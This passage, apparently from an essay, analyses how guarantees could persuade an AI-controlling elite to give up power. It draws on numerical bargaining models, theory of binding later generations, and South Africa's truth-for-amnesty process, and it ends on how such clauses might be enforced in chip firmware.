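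A deposit that the state would forfeit is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them over a network. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. Since the United States could use the chips the whole time, the deposit could stay abroad indefinitely. If the deposit had to be returned, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. It might also try to recapture the chips by force, but it would then have to attack two countries at once.

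A state could also limit itself with weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or with systems that would disable some of its own key assets if it struck first. It would be simpler to build weapons that don't work outside an agreed area, because a weapon can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. But none of these limits would help much if the state secretly built other weapons without them.

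Patell and Guest doubt that any of this would fully reassure rivals certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and would want to use it against them. Less certain rivals are easier to reassure. Suppose a rival sees a 40% chance that such dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would achieve it, and a 30% chance that it would then abuse it. The overall risk is 6%, and measures that halve the chance of abuse would reduce that risk to 3%.

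A small change like this could also determine whether an elite leaves. If its guarantee would be 75% reliable with a trustworthy guarantor, a 6% risk that the guarantor betrays the elite lowers this to 70.5%, just too low for the elite to leave. A 3% risk lowers it to about 73%, which is enough.

### Several guarantors

With several guarantors, the new government would have to win over all of them, but each might leave the others to punish a breach. Suppose each guarantor has a 20% chance of having secretly changed sides. A loyal guarantor loses 5 if a breach goes unpunished and 1 if it punishes the breach itself, and one guarantor is enough to punish it. They decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

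A loyal guarantor will act only if the chance that nobody else does is at least 1/5. With two or more guarantors, the chances settle where that condition is just met. If q is the chance that any one of n guarantors fails to act, then

qⁿ⁻¹ = 1/5,

and the chance that nobody acts is qⁿ.

| Number of guarantors | Chance that each one fails to act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
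| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

A second guarantor helps a great deal in this example, but adding more makes it more likely that nobody acts. Real guarantors could consult each other, which should help, but consultation didn't save the settlement in Cyprus. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its constitution. They agreed to consult each other after a breach, and each reserved the right to act alone if they couldn't act together. In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup there. Turkey cited the treaty and invaded five days later, and its troops still occupy the north. Britain had bases on the island but did not use force to restore the constitution.

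The settlement could name one guarantor to act first and keep the others in reserve. But the first might still leave the job to the reserves, so it would need to face a penalty for missing its turn. If the penalty worked, three guarantors would fail only when all of them had changed sides, which has a 0.8% chance in the example.

Alternatively, the punishment could go ahead unless the guarantors voted to stop it. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. But a dishonest guarantor could also start the process. If each of three guarantors had a 5% chance of making a false report in any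 year, there would be at least one false report in about 14% of years.

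## What stronger enforcement costs later majorities

A device that stops one government from breaking an exit guarantee also stops the governments that follow. Suppose that 25 years after an exit, journalists find records showing that the old elite used its AI systems to bankrupt and jail its critics. Most voters now want a trial and want the elite's property back. If either step would shut down the chips that run the country's hospitals, voters will probably get neither, even though those under 43 were too young to vote when the negotiators made the deal.

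The worry about such cases rests on four claims.

1. People who hold power obtain the settlement by refusing to leave without it.
2. The people it later binds never agreed to it.
3. Earlier settlements contained injustices, and later generations corrected some of them because they could change or break the terms.
4. Reliable enforcement takes that possibility away.

If all four claims are true, stronger enforcement will make permanent some injustices that would otherwise have ended. The third has the most evidence, and the fourth depends heavily on what the guarantee covers.

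### A bargain under pressure

Courts don't usually enforce a promise that someone made at gunpoint. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is likewise void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. An elite that refuses to hand over a country's AI systems until it gets immunity seems to be using similar coercion.

A ban on all bargains made under pressure would rule out most peace agreements. Both sides are usually under pressure in an exit, since the elite negotiates partly because it fears losing everything. It also matters how the elite got its power. A company that built its systems lawfully had some right to what it agrees to give up, whereas a junta that seized the data centres is getting something in exchange for returning what it took.

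South Africa's 1994 transition shows how much a departing government can get when it controls the process. According to Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), the apartheid government's party kept a place in the cabinet for five years, and the cabinet had to decide by consensus. Some white communities could veto local policies that affected them, and soldiers, police and officials kept their jobs. Inequality was higher two decades later than at the end of apartheid. Albertus and Menaldo blame the settlement for much of this, although many other things shaped the economy in those years.

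Deals between elites can also turn out well. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer argue in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* that a new constitution is likely to strengthen liberal democracy when several elites with different supporters agree on it. Groups that share power during drafting tend to adopt rules that protect the opposition without unduly weakening the majority. If they are right, the number of groups with a real say matters more than whether anyone felt pressure. A private deal between an AI company and one opposition party would do badly by that standard.

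### Binding people who never agreed

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he estimated that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that period, and that enforcing one longer was "an act of force, and not of right". By his reckoning, a forty-year guarantee would bind two generations of voters who had no part in it.

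Madison replied that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens, and may owe something in return. One of his examples was a debt that an earlier generation took on to repel a conquest. An exit guarantee could be a similar debt if it ended an elite's rule when nothing else could have.

Thomas Paine took up the question in *Rights of Man* (1791), replying to Edmund Burke, who had cited a declaration by the English Parliament a century earlier that bound later generations to the crown for ever. Paine called governing from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". But he thought an old law could stay in force without being renewed, because the living could repeal it and have chosen not to. Jefferson had already rejected this answer, on the grounds that bribery and faction can prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. A guarantee that voters have no power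 to repeal fails Paine's test as well as Jefferson's stricter one.

*Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), by the political theorist Stephen Holmes, is the best-known modern defence of binding successors. Holmes argued that some rules create powers as well as limiting them. Voters can't choose a government unless existing rules fix who may vote and when, and protect people who criticise the government. A generation that inherits such rules doesn't have to fight over them again. The rules also prevent today's majority from abolishing the elections that the next majority will need.

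In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster argued that individuals may reasonably restrict their own future choices to guard against a weakness they can foresee. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he doubted that this argument applied to most constitutions, because the people who write them often want to bind others rather than themselves. An exit guarantee fits his later view, since most of the people it restrains will take office after the negotiators have retired.

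Holmes's argument supports some parts of a settlement much better than others. A ban on jailing people without trial protects both former rulers and everyone who may later lose an election. A clause that reserves a tenth of the country's computing hours for the elite's businesses does nothing to help later voters govern themselves, so its defenders need some other argument.

### How inherited constitutions changed

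Albertus and Menaldo's book covers 80 periods of democracy that began under a constitution inherited from a dictatorship, in 49 countries between 1800 and 2006. In 50 of them, the new democracy changed the constitution in some way. In eight, dictatorship returned before any change, and the other 22 constitutions were still unchanged in 2006.

Most changes did little for ordinary voters. Albertus and Menaldo list 26 constitutions that countries scrapped, and only 12 cases in which the first major amendments reduced the old elite's advantages. Even a new constitution could add protections for the wealthy. Spain's 1978 constitution lifted a ban on political parties but also strengthened property rights. Amendments can also serve the old elite. In 1993 and 1994, Bolivia's parliament, worried about popular demands for reform, raised the majority needed to change the constitution.

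Some of the changes that favoured the majority were large. Chile's amendments of the 1960s and 1970 made it easier for the government to expropriate land and gave illiterate people the right to vote. Peru amended its constitution in 1964 to make land reform easier. Panama abolished its standing army in 1994.

Later generations sometimes got such reforms through a second bargain, without breaking a promise. The Netherlands, Sweden and Belgium gave all men the vote between 1917 and 1921, after the old elites had secured proportional representation, which protected their seats in parliament. Other changes, like the rulings that undid amnesties in Argentina and El Salvador, took away a protection without the consent of the people who relied on it. If a device gave the elite a veto, later majorities could still bargain for reforms, but they could not remove a protection without the elite's consent.

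Albertus and Menaldo estimate that the death of the former dictator raises the rate at which democracies amend or scrap an inherited constitution by 156%, holding income, military size and natural resources constant. As a check, they looked at caretaker leaders who had held office for less than a year to organise elections. The deaths of these leaders had no detectable effect, as one would expect if the dictator's own influence mattered.

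If the chance that voters change the constitution is 3% a year while the dictator lives, the chance that they change it within 20 years is 46%. At the rate that follows his death, about 7.7% a year, that chance rises to 80%.

Economic crises also raise the rate of change, but only after the dictator's death. Albertus and Menaldo measure crises by counting how many of the previous five years had unusually poor growth for that country. Adding their two coefficients gives a large increase of about 70% for each such year after his death. They report 123%, but that is the difference between the effect after his death and the effect before it.

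Albertus and Menaldo's earlier article, *Gaming Democracy* (2013), uses worldwide data from 1972 to 2008 to examine how much money inherited rules cost voters. Democracies redistributed more than dictatorships only where elites were politically weak during the transition, for example because they faced a revolution. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution instead of using one left by the outgoing elite. The result holds for three measures of redistribution.

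A strong elite might write the constitution and also block redistribution by other means, such as owning the newspapers. Albertus and Menaldo use instrumental variables to deal with this. They used the same method in their work on the fates of dictators, where some of the estimates were too large to believe. Less redistribution also isn't always unjust. But the finding fits the worry that terms set by a departing elite keep affecting ordinary people long after the elite has gone.

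### What a reliable device would take away

Albertus and Menaldo attribute the effect of a dictator's death to how his protections work. Some, such as a senate seat for life, belong to him personally. Others need allies to defend them, and these allies find it harder to coordinate once he is gone. A lock on a chip doesn't depend on his survival or his allies' coordination, and AI systems might preserve a settlement far longer than a group of ageing officers could. In the example above, the annual chance of change might then stay at 3% or fall close to zero.

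The burden of permanent enforcement on later voters depends on what was promised. A guarantee of personal safety ends when the last protected person dies, so making it permanent would restrict later voters little after a few decades. Property passes to heirs, and a reserved share of computing power could go to a company that exists indefinitely, so the burden of locking in either of these could grow every year.

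Reliable enforcement can also make the promise itself smaller. In the original example, staying in power was worth 60 to the elite and a broken promise 10. If p is the chance that the promise holds, a kept promise must be worth at least

(60 − 10(1 − p)) / p

for the elite to leave.

| Chance that the promise holds | Least that a kept promise must be worth |
|---|---|
| 71% | 80 |
| 80% | 72.5 |
| 90% | 65.6 |
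| 100% | 60 |

If enforcement were certain, the negotiators could therefore offer a quarter less than at 71%. For example, they might let the elite keep its houses but not its shares. Later voters would have no way out of the deal, but it would take less from them. Those voters benefit only if the negotiators use the stronger enforcement to concede less, and an elite that bargains well could demand both certain enforcement and the full 80.

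### When the alternative is no majority at all

Defenders of a binding guarantee can reply that without it, the elite would have stayed in power and the later majority that resents the settlement would have no vote.

This reply is strongest when the elite is hard to remove. Suppose the elite has a 10% chance each year of losing power without a deal, so people would wait ten years on average. Suppose also that the guarantee takes away a fifth of what self-government is worth to them. They then lose as much in five years under the guarantee as in one year under the old elite, so after 50 years they have lost as much as they would have by waiting.

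If the elite has a 20% chance of falling each year, the guarantee is worthwhile for up to 25 years. If automation has cut that chance to 1%, the guarantee is worthwhile for up to 500 years. These calculations leave out the violence that might come with a collapse, and counting it would strengthen the case for a deal. They also leave out that the people who gain most from an early exit are alive when the negotiators sign, while most of the burden of a long guarantee falls on people who come later.

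The reply fails if the elite would have left at about the same time anyway. It also fails if a shorter or narrower guarantee would have persuaded the elite to leave, because then only that smaller guarantee was needed to make the later majority possible. Nobody can observe the least an elite would have accepted, and the elite has good reason to exaggerate it. Negotiators who want the deal signed before the next election may not question the elite's demands very closely.

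An exit may not lead to majority rule, either. Larcom and colleagues give the example of Idi Amin, who lived in Saudi Arabia after losing power in Uganda. The Saudis paid him a monthly allowance on condition that he stayed out of politics. But his successor, Milton Obote, is held responsible for even more deaths than Amin. A guarantee for an AI-controlling elite would achieve very little if the elite's systems passed to another small group.

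Even where the reply succeeds, it justifies only the guarantees the elite needed to leave. It does not justify shielding members of the elite from prosecution for crimes they commit afterwards, or stopping a later parliament from taxing them like everyone else.

### Claims that belong to victims

A state can decide not to prosecute, but it is less clear that it can give up what someone else is owed. If a regime took a woman's house and killed her son, she may want the house back, compensation, and an account of what happened to him. A majority of her fellow citizens might gladly trade these claims for a peaceful exit, even though the claims belong to her.

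Governments have barred victims from suing before. In the Algiers Accords, the United States promised to bar the 52 Americans held in Tehran from suing Iran over their captivity. The hostages at least got their freedom from the same deal. Congress did not approve compensation for them until December 2015. They could receive up to $10,000 for each day they had been held, and the money did not come from the Iranian government.

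In South Africa, the relatives of several murdered activists, including Steve Biko, went to court to challenge a law under which a killer who received amnesty could no longer be sued. The Constitutional Court upheld the law in July 1996. It recognised how much the families were losing, but held that the transition might not have happened without an amnesty, and that killers would have little reason to tell the truth if they could still be sued. It also pointed out that the state could offer reparations.

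The court's reasoning is a version of the reply about later majorities, but it is weaker when applied to victims. Voters as a group receive self-government in exchange for what they give up. Victims who survived the old regime give up far more than everyone else for the same share of self-government, and those who died under it receive nothing.

Consent is even harder to obtain when people don't know they have been harmed. Someone an AI system had secretly blacklisted might think she was just unlucky with employers. If the settlement let the elite destroy the system's records, she would lose her claim without ever learning she had one.

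A settlement could keep these claims outside the guarantee. The elite might avoid prison but still have to hand over its records and pay into a fund for victims. If the payments cost the elite 5, a kept promise is worth 75 instead of 80, and the promise must be about 77% reliable instead of 71% for the elite to leave. With perfect enforcement, the elite could pay up to 20 and still be willing to leave. Stronger enforcement could therefore help victims, but only if someone represents them at the negotiations.

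### Worse behaviour before the exit

The exit terms offered to rulers also affect what they do while still in power. Larcom and colleagues model this in two periods. A ruler first decides how many crimes to commit. Foreign governments, which can't yet remove him, then decide whether to offer him an amnesty if he leaves. If they don't, he commits more crimes in the second period and may face punishment at the end of it.

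Rulers differ in how much they gain from crime, which the model calls θ. Committing x crimes in a period is worth θ log x to a ruler. Each crime costs him γ to carry out and φ in expected punishment. One more crime adds θ/x to his benefit, so he stops when θ/x equals γ + φ. If he isn't trying to get an amnesty, he therefore commits

x = θ / (γ + φ)

crimes in each period.

The foreign governments have threatened to punish him, so an amnesty damages their credibility and encourages other rulers. Let Λ be that loss, measured in crimes. They will offer an amnesty only if they expect him to commit at least Λ crimes in the second period. They can't see θ and have to guess it from what he has done so far. A ruler who isn't quite bad enough to be offered an amnesty can therefore commit extra crimes to look worse than he is.

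Suppose that γ + φ is 1, so that θ is the number of crimes a ruler would choose to commit. Let Λ be 10, let all types of ruler be equally common, and let an amnesty leave a ruler 1 better off than staying. In the model, a ruler must then commit about 12.3 crimes to get an amnesty. Every ruler who would have chosen between 7.7 and 12.3 commits 12.3 instead, so one who would have stopped at 8 commits 54% more. The threshold is above 10 because the governments know that some rulers are pretending, and the average ruler in this group would otherwise commit 10.

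Larcom and colleagues use the model to study tougher threats of prosecution, which deter some people from seeking power and make some rulers commit fewer crimes. But they also make an amnesty more embarrassing to grant, so rulers who want one have to do more harm to get it. After Italy passed a law in 1991 that froze the assets of hostages' families, kidnappings became rarer but longer and more gruesome. In Congo, the rebel leader Bosco Ntaganda's group attacked the city of Goma after the government moved to enforce his indictment by the International Criminal Court. A spokesman said the group only wanted the government to negotiate. The tactic failed, and Ntaganda surrendered in March 2013. These examples fit the model, but commanders have many reasons to attack cities.

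The paper doesn't consider an amnesty that technology makes certain, but its model can be used to explore the possible effects. If certainty raises the gain from an amnesty from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to about 14.1 crimes, and every ruler who would have committed between 5.9 and 14.1 crimes now commits 14.1. At a gain of 20, every ruler below the threshold would try to reach it. Larcom and colleagues mention this extreme case but consider it unlikely. An AI-controlling elite might likewise try to reach the threshold by connecting unsafe systems to the power grid.

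Certainty wouldn't have this effect if the other side used it to offer a less generous retirement, since the gain from an amnesty would then stay at 1. It also wouldn't have this effect if the device made refusals certain too, since rulers in the model behave worse only because they know that foreign governments will give in once the harm is great enough. For example, key holders could announce in advance that the locks would never protect anyone who deliberately endangered the public after a set date.

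That rule would leave an elite that had already crossed the line with no way out. *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, a companion paper to the amnesty model, describes this trap. A ruler's past crimes make further repression more useful to him, so he may continue it even though he regrets having started. A firm rule would probably deter many elites from making things worse, but it could make the few that ignored it much harder to remove.

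### Commitment as a tool of extortion

Reliable promises can also make extortion more profitable. Hammond and colleagues use the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays. The victim is more likely to pay if the hacker can prove that payment will unlock the files. An exit guarantee instead makes the side making the payment more trustworthy, but this can encourage extortion in the same way.

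Suppose the leaders of an AI company are considering seizing power, with a 20% chance of success. Ordinary life is worth 18 to them, and a failed attempt is worth 5. If holding power is worth 60, the attempt has an expected value of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5, or 16, so they don't try. If they could then exchange that power for a guaranteed retirement worth 80, the expected value would rise to 20 and they would go ahead. A country with a perfect system for protecting departing elites might therefore encourage people to seize power in order to trade it for a protected retirement.

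Each side could also try to bind itself before the other does. An elite might program its systems to attack the power grid unless it received an amnesty by a certain date. The opposition might lock in a ban on amnesties that it couldn't lift itself. Either move would work if the other side saw it in time and was still free to give way. If both sides did this at the same time, the attack would go ahead although neither wanted it. Hammond and colleagues warn of such commitment races between AI systems.

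They also describe how little an override can help when people trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to stop the system, but they trusted it. If nobody were allowed to override an enforcer, later voters would have no chance to stop it.

Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the kinds of commitments AI systems may make and keeping people involved where the stakes are high. For exit guarantees, one rule might allow machines to enforce promises but not threats. This rule would be hard to write because a chip lock protects a former elite through the threat of shutting down the country's computers. A forfeited deposit would be easier to allow, since the government would lose only what it had agreed to put at risk.

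## Guarantees that can be revised

An exit guarantee usually bundles several promises, and some can be harder to change than others. A settlement could make it almost impossible to kill a former ruler while leaving parliament free to buy back his data centres. Whether this arrangement would satisfy an AI-controlling elite depends on which promises it values most and how likely it thinks it is to lose the others.

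### What each promise stops voters from doing

A promise not to torture or kill former rulers barely restricts self-government, because no reasonable policy requires breaking it. Immunity from prosecution restricts it more, because it denies voters and victims trials they may badly want. But a government can still run schools, set taxes and hold elections without prosecuting a few dozen people.

Protecting ordinary wealth, such as houses and savings, restricts later governments very little if the owners pay the same taxes as everyone else. Protecting AI holdings restricts governments more, because whoever owns the data centres a country relies on has influence over its jobs, prices and public services, and that influence may grow. A veto over policy is the most restrictive promise, since it lets the elite keep part of the power it was supposed to hand over.

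| Promise | What later voters lose | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily safety | Almost nothing | Permanent, without exceptions |
| Freedom from prosecution | Trials for past crimes | Strong, but only for crimes the person has disclosed |
| Ordinary wealth | Special seizures, but not general taxes | Strong, though the state may take property at a fair price |
| AI holdings | Control over a growing part of the economy | Revocable at a set price, with an expiry date |
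| Vetoes over policy | Part of the power to govern | None, or a few years at most |

Locks, bonds and foreign guarantors are therefore easiest to justify for bodily safety and hardest to justify for vetoes. An elite may not share these priorities, though. In the original example, a kept promise is worth 80 to the elite and a broken one 10. Suppose that of the difference of 70, 30 comes from safety, 15 from freedom from prosecution, 10 from ordinary wealth, 10 from AI holdings and 5 from a veto. If the first three are certain, the elite keeps 65 even if voters take the rest immediately. That is more than the 60 it gets by staying in power, so it leaves.

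Another elite might care more about power and value the same five promises at 15, 10, 10, 20 and 15. The first three would then leave it with only 45, and it would stay unless someone offered it another 15, perhaps as payment for three-quarters of its AI holdings. Adding up the values is crude because the value of one promise can depend on another. A house, for example, is worth little to a man in prison. Some elites may also want a veto mainly because they don't trust the promise of safety, so making that promise more reliable would make the veto worth less to them.

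### Consent or a price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways for the law to protect a right. Under a property rule, nobody can take the right unless its holder agrees to sell it. Under a liability rule, someone else can take it by paying a price set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienable right can't be transferred, even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The same house can fall under all three rules. A neighbour needs the owner's consent to buy it, the state can take it at an official price, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale that the owner made while drunk.

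A chip lock that can't be changed without the elite's signature protects the elite with a property rule. If parliament can revoke the guarantee without the elite's consent but must pay compensation, the elite is protected by a liability rule. Bodily safety should be inalienable, so that no government can pressure a former ruler into selling his protection against torture.

The original example shows how much difference a price can make. Let r be the chance that a later majority revokes the guarantee. If it pays nothing, r can be at most about 29%, because the elite needs a 71% chance that the promise holds. If compensation leaves the elite with 45 instead of 10, the elite goes only when

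80(1 − r) + 45r ≥ 60,

and r can be as high as 20/35, or about 57%. Over forty years, the elite could then accept a yearly risk of about 2.1% instead of 0.8%. Later voters would have a much better chance of correcting the settlement, and the elite would still have left.

The example assumes that the elite acts as one person, cares only about average outcomes, and minds a late revocation as much as an early one. Real people might want a larger reward for accepting a 57% chance of loss. The example also assumes that money can make up for the loss, which is plausible for shares but much less so for years in prison. It also doesn't allow for a government that ignores the procedure. If there is also a 10% chance of an outright breach that leaves the elite with 10, the acceptable chance of a paid revocation falls from 57% to about 37%.

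Most importantly, the elite has to believe it would be paid, but a promise of compensation is itself time-inconsistent. If the elite thinks it has only an even chance of being paid, revocation is worth 27.5 to it on average, and the highest r it will accept is about 38%. An outside custodian would have to hold the money before the exit, and the sum would have to grow with the assets it is meant to replace.

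Setting the price is difficult too. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a commentary on the 1972 article, explains that property rules suit cases where a value is hard to fix in advance and bargaining is easy, while liability rules suit the opposite case. The value of AI holdings twenty years from now is very hard to fix, which seems to favour requiring consent. But a former elite that knows the government can't buy elsewhere can hold out for almost any sum. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) notes that a liability rule lets people who value a right more highly obtain it without negotiating first. For AI holdings, a holdout is probably a greater danger than a wrong price, especially if independent valuers can update the price each year.

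Putting a price on revoking a promise also doesn't separate fair revocations from merely popular ones. Suppose revoking a promise costs the government 40. A government that would gain 50 by revoking it before an election will do so, while one that would gain 30 by correcting a real injustice won't. A government made very rich by AI might barely notice the cost.

Paying an elite to give up what it should never have had also raises a moral objection. Calabresi and Melamed point out that giving someone a right makes him richer than he would be if he had to buy it, and such a payment enriches the elite in the same way. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million. The people they had enslaved received no money, and most had to go on working for their former owners for several more years. The payment helped get abolition through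 Parliament, but it treated the owners as the ones losing something. A settlement could reduce this problem by limiting compensation to property that the elite acquired lawfully, although someone would have to decide which property qualified.

### Expiry dates and slow repeal

The simplest way to make a promise open to revision is to give it an expiry date. The protection ends on a fixed day, so voters don't have to overcome opposition to remove it. An expiry date also makes an early breach less tempting, because a government can get the same result without penalty by waiting.

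Whether an elite accepts an expiry date depends on how much it cares about the distant future. Suppose a promise kept for forty years is worth 80, with its benefits spread evenly over that time. If the promise is certain for twenty years and worthless afterwards, an elite that counts all years equally values it at 45 and stays. An elite that discounts the future at 5% a year values it at about 61, just enough to leave.

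When a guarantee of immunity is about to expire, former rulers who expect arrest have every reason to flee, hide their money or try to regain power. Reducing a guarantee gradually avoids this sudden loss. If the elite's businesses start with a tenth of the country's computing hours, for example, their share could fall by half a percentage point a year and reach zero after twenty years. This works for shares and computing hours, but immunity from prosecution is harder to phase out because a person is either arrested or not, and guarantees of bodily safety shouldn't expire at all.

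Rules that slow repeal don't fix the date when it could happen. Parliament might need a two-thirds majority and might have to vote for repeal twice, with an election in between. Suppose there are ten parliaments over forty years. Each has a 40% chance of containing a simple majority for repeal and a 15% chance of containing a two-thirds majority, regardless of what happened in the previous parliament.

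| What repeal requires | Chance of repeal within forty years |
|---|---|
| A simple majority in one parliament | More than 99% |
| Two-thirds in one parliament | 80% |
| A simple majority in two parliaments in a row | 71% |
| Two-thirds in two parliaments in a row | 17% |

Only the last rule keeps the risk below the 29% that the elite would accept without compensation. But support for repeal probably carries over from one parliament to the next. If the next parliament has a 50% chance of confirming a successful first vote, the risk under that rule rises from 17% to about 48%. That is too high for an elite that would get no compensation, but acceptable to one that trusts it would be left with 45. Slow repeal and compensation therefore work better together than alone.

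Delay protects the elite from sudden anger, but it also gives them several years' warning, which they could use to move assets abroad or buy influence. Under a two-thirds rule, they need only slightly more than a third of the members to block repeal, and a very rich group might manage that for decades. Victims who were old at the time of the exit may die before the second vote.

### Protection that people can lose

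A forfeiture clause removes protection from people who do something they agreed not to do, such as hiding a crime or plotting to return to power. Unlike with repeal, the elite largely controls whether it loses protection this way. Someone who hid nothing and has really retired should keep their protection, so a well-run forfeiture clause doesn't make an honest elite less willing to leave.

Such clauses are common. *Amnesties and Inclusive Political Settlements* (Mallinder, 2018) examined 289 amnesties from conflicts and peace processes and found that only 37% were unconditional. The most common conditions require fighters to disarm, renounce violence and not reoffend. Conditions that help victims, such as telling the truth or contributing to reparations, are rarer, and state officials and soldiers are more likely than rebels to get an unconditional amnesty. Mallinder suggests the balance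 of power in negotiations may explain this, since people resist terms that damage their reputations. An AI-controlling elite would probably accept a ban on coups more readily than a duty to confess.

The drafting matters because a ban on returning to power by force is easy to defend, but a ban on standing for election would also limit the choices of voters, some of whom might want the old leaders back. Few people would call it a coup if a former chief executive regained some influence by advising a new AI company.

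Forfeiture should also be partial. If someone conceals one murder, he could lose his immunity for that murder but keep his house and his protection against torture. If a single discovery would make him lose everything, he has a strong reason to destroy evidence and intimidate witnesses.

Mistaken findings do count against the guarantee. Suppose the government may accuse a protected person of concealment every two years, and the tribunal wrongly agrees 2% of the time. Over forty years, the chance of at least one wrongful finding is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. That exceeds the 29% limit if each finding makes the person lose everything. The settlement could require new evidence for each case and make the government pay the costs of failed accusations.

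### South Africa's exchange of truth for amnesty

South Africa tried the best-known exchange of disclosure for amnesty. In the negotiations of the early 1990s, the governing National Party wanted a general amnesty and the African National Congress (ANC) resisted. They compromised on a clause in the interim constitution saying that amnesty "shall be granted" for political offences, with the procedure left to a later law. The parliament elected in 1994 wrote that law in 1995. The old rulers thus left with a firm promise of amnesty, but the new majority had a large say in its conditions.

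The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (2003), which the law created, describes how its Amnesty Committee worked. Individuals had to apply in writing and under oath, for particular acts committed between March 1960 and May 1994. Each act had to be an offence with a political objective. Applicants had to disclose all the relevant facts, including other people's roles, but the law did not require them to show remorse. The committee had to hold a public hearing for killings, torture and other gross abuses. Amnesty ended all criminal and civil liability for the act. If the committee refused amnesty, prosecutors could proceed, but they could not use what the applicant had told the committee or any evidence it had led them to.

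The committee received 7,115 applications. By June 2001 it had granted amnesty to 1,160 people, about 16% of applicants, according to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Truth and Justice* (2003). That low rate is a misleading measure of how strictly the committee treated political offenders, because about 65% of the applications came from people in custody, many of whom had committed ordinary crimes and had little to lose by applying. The committee decided 5,489 applications without a hearing. Of 109 applicants aligned with the Inkatha Freedom Party, a rival of the ANC, 60 succeeded, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*.

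Offering amnesty in exchange for disclosure worked best on people who expected to be prosecuted. Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, received two life terms plus 212 years in 1996. He then told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission what he knew, and many security policemen applied for amnesty because he had implicated them. The Mail & Guardian's *Eugene ‘Prime Evil’ de Kock testifies at Khampepe Commission* (2026) recounts that the amnesty committee granted him amnesty for some crimes and refused it for some of the most serious. Courts had not convicted senior soldiers in the same way, and only 31 members of the defence force applied, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Soldiers may also have feared that the amnesty wouldn't cover crimes in neighbouring countries.

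An example with invented numbers shows why the threat of prosecution matters. Suppose that staying silent and escaping prosecution is worth 80 to an offender, a public confession followed by amnesty is worth 70, and a conviction is worth 10. Confessing is better for him only if his chance of being convicted after staying silent is more than one in seven, about 14%. The police apparently thought their risk was above a threshold like this, and the army apparently didn't.

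Even those who confessed could choose what to reveal. The committee interpreted "full disclosure" to mean everything about the incident in the application, so an applicant could confess to a killing that investigators were likely to discover and say nothing about another. The applicant could still be prosecuted for the second killing if somebody discovered it. The committee defended its reading of the law but accepted that criticism of the law itself was "serious and substantial". An exit guarantee for an AI-controlling elite could require a full inventory of its models, data centres and secret operations, and treat a deliberate omission as concealment.

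The committee could not reopen its own decisions, and nobody could appeal. An applicant or victim could ask the High Court only whether a decision was justifiable. This made the amnesties hard to undo, but it left few ways to deal with a lie that came to light later. It also made mistakes more serious. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reports that in November 1997 the committee granted amnesty to 37 ANC members without hearing evidence, in an order that described their offences only in general terms. A court set those decisions aside the next year.

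The bigger failure came afterwards, in the case of the Pebco Three, activists whom the security police killed in 1985. The committee refused amnesty to most of the officers who applied for it over the killings, and prosecutors brought charges in 2004, but court challenges stalled the case. One of the accused, Gideon Nieuwoudt, died in 2005. In 2009 a court ordered the justice department to reconvene an amnesty committee for the case. The department never did, and prosecutors never reinstated the charges, according to evidence reported in Daily Maverick's *Saw nothing, heard nothing, former justice minister Jeff Radebe tells inquiry* (2026).

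A judicial inquiry led by the retired judge Sisi Khampepe is examining whether anyone deliberately blocked such cases. Jeff Radebe, a former justice minister, told it that the policy was to prosecute people who had not come forward. But a task team appointed in 2004 had considered further amnesty, according to TimesLIVE's *‘You’re asking the wrong person’* (2026). Former president Thabo Mbeki has called claims of a secret immunity deal a "complete fabrication" and said the prosecuting authority was responsible for the delays. A 2023 review by the lawyer Dumisa Ntsebeza found that prosecutors had not pursued the cases adequately, according to EWN's *NPA accused of failing constitutional duties in apartheid-era crime cases* (2026). After a third extension, the inquiry's final report is due by 31 May 2027, according to SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026).

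Whatever the inquiry finds, many people who refused the exchange did as well as those who accepted it, while keeping their secrets. A future elite could reasonably conclude that staying silent is the better choice. The threat to prosecute has to be as credible as the promise of amnesty, which suggests that the settlement should fund an independent prosecutor for many years and give victims the right to force a decision in court.

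Victims also had to wait for reparations, while successful amnesty applicants were free of liability at once. The commission had recommended paying about 2.9 billion rand over six years, but by early 2003 the government had set aside only 800 million and published no policy for paying most of it. A settlement could put the victims' money in escrow before any amnesty takes effect.

### Clauses in code, and who judges them

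An expiry date is easy to implement in software. A rule in a chip's firmware could reserve some computing hours until a set date. The chip would need a reliable source of the date, or its operator could set the clock forward and end the guarantee early. A deliberately slow repeal process is harder to implement. The chip might delete the rule after receiving signed certificates showing that parliament had voted for repeal twice, with an election between the votes. An election authority controlled by the new government could issue false certificates, so an outside observer would need to sign them as well.

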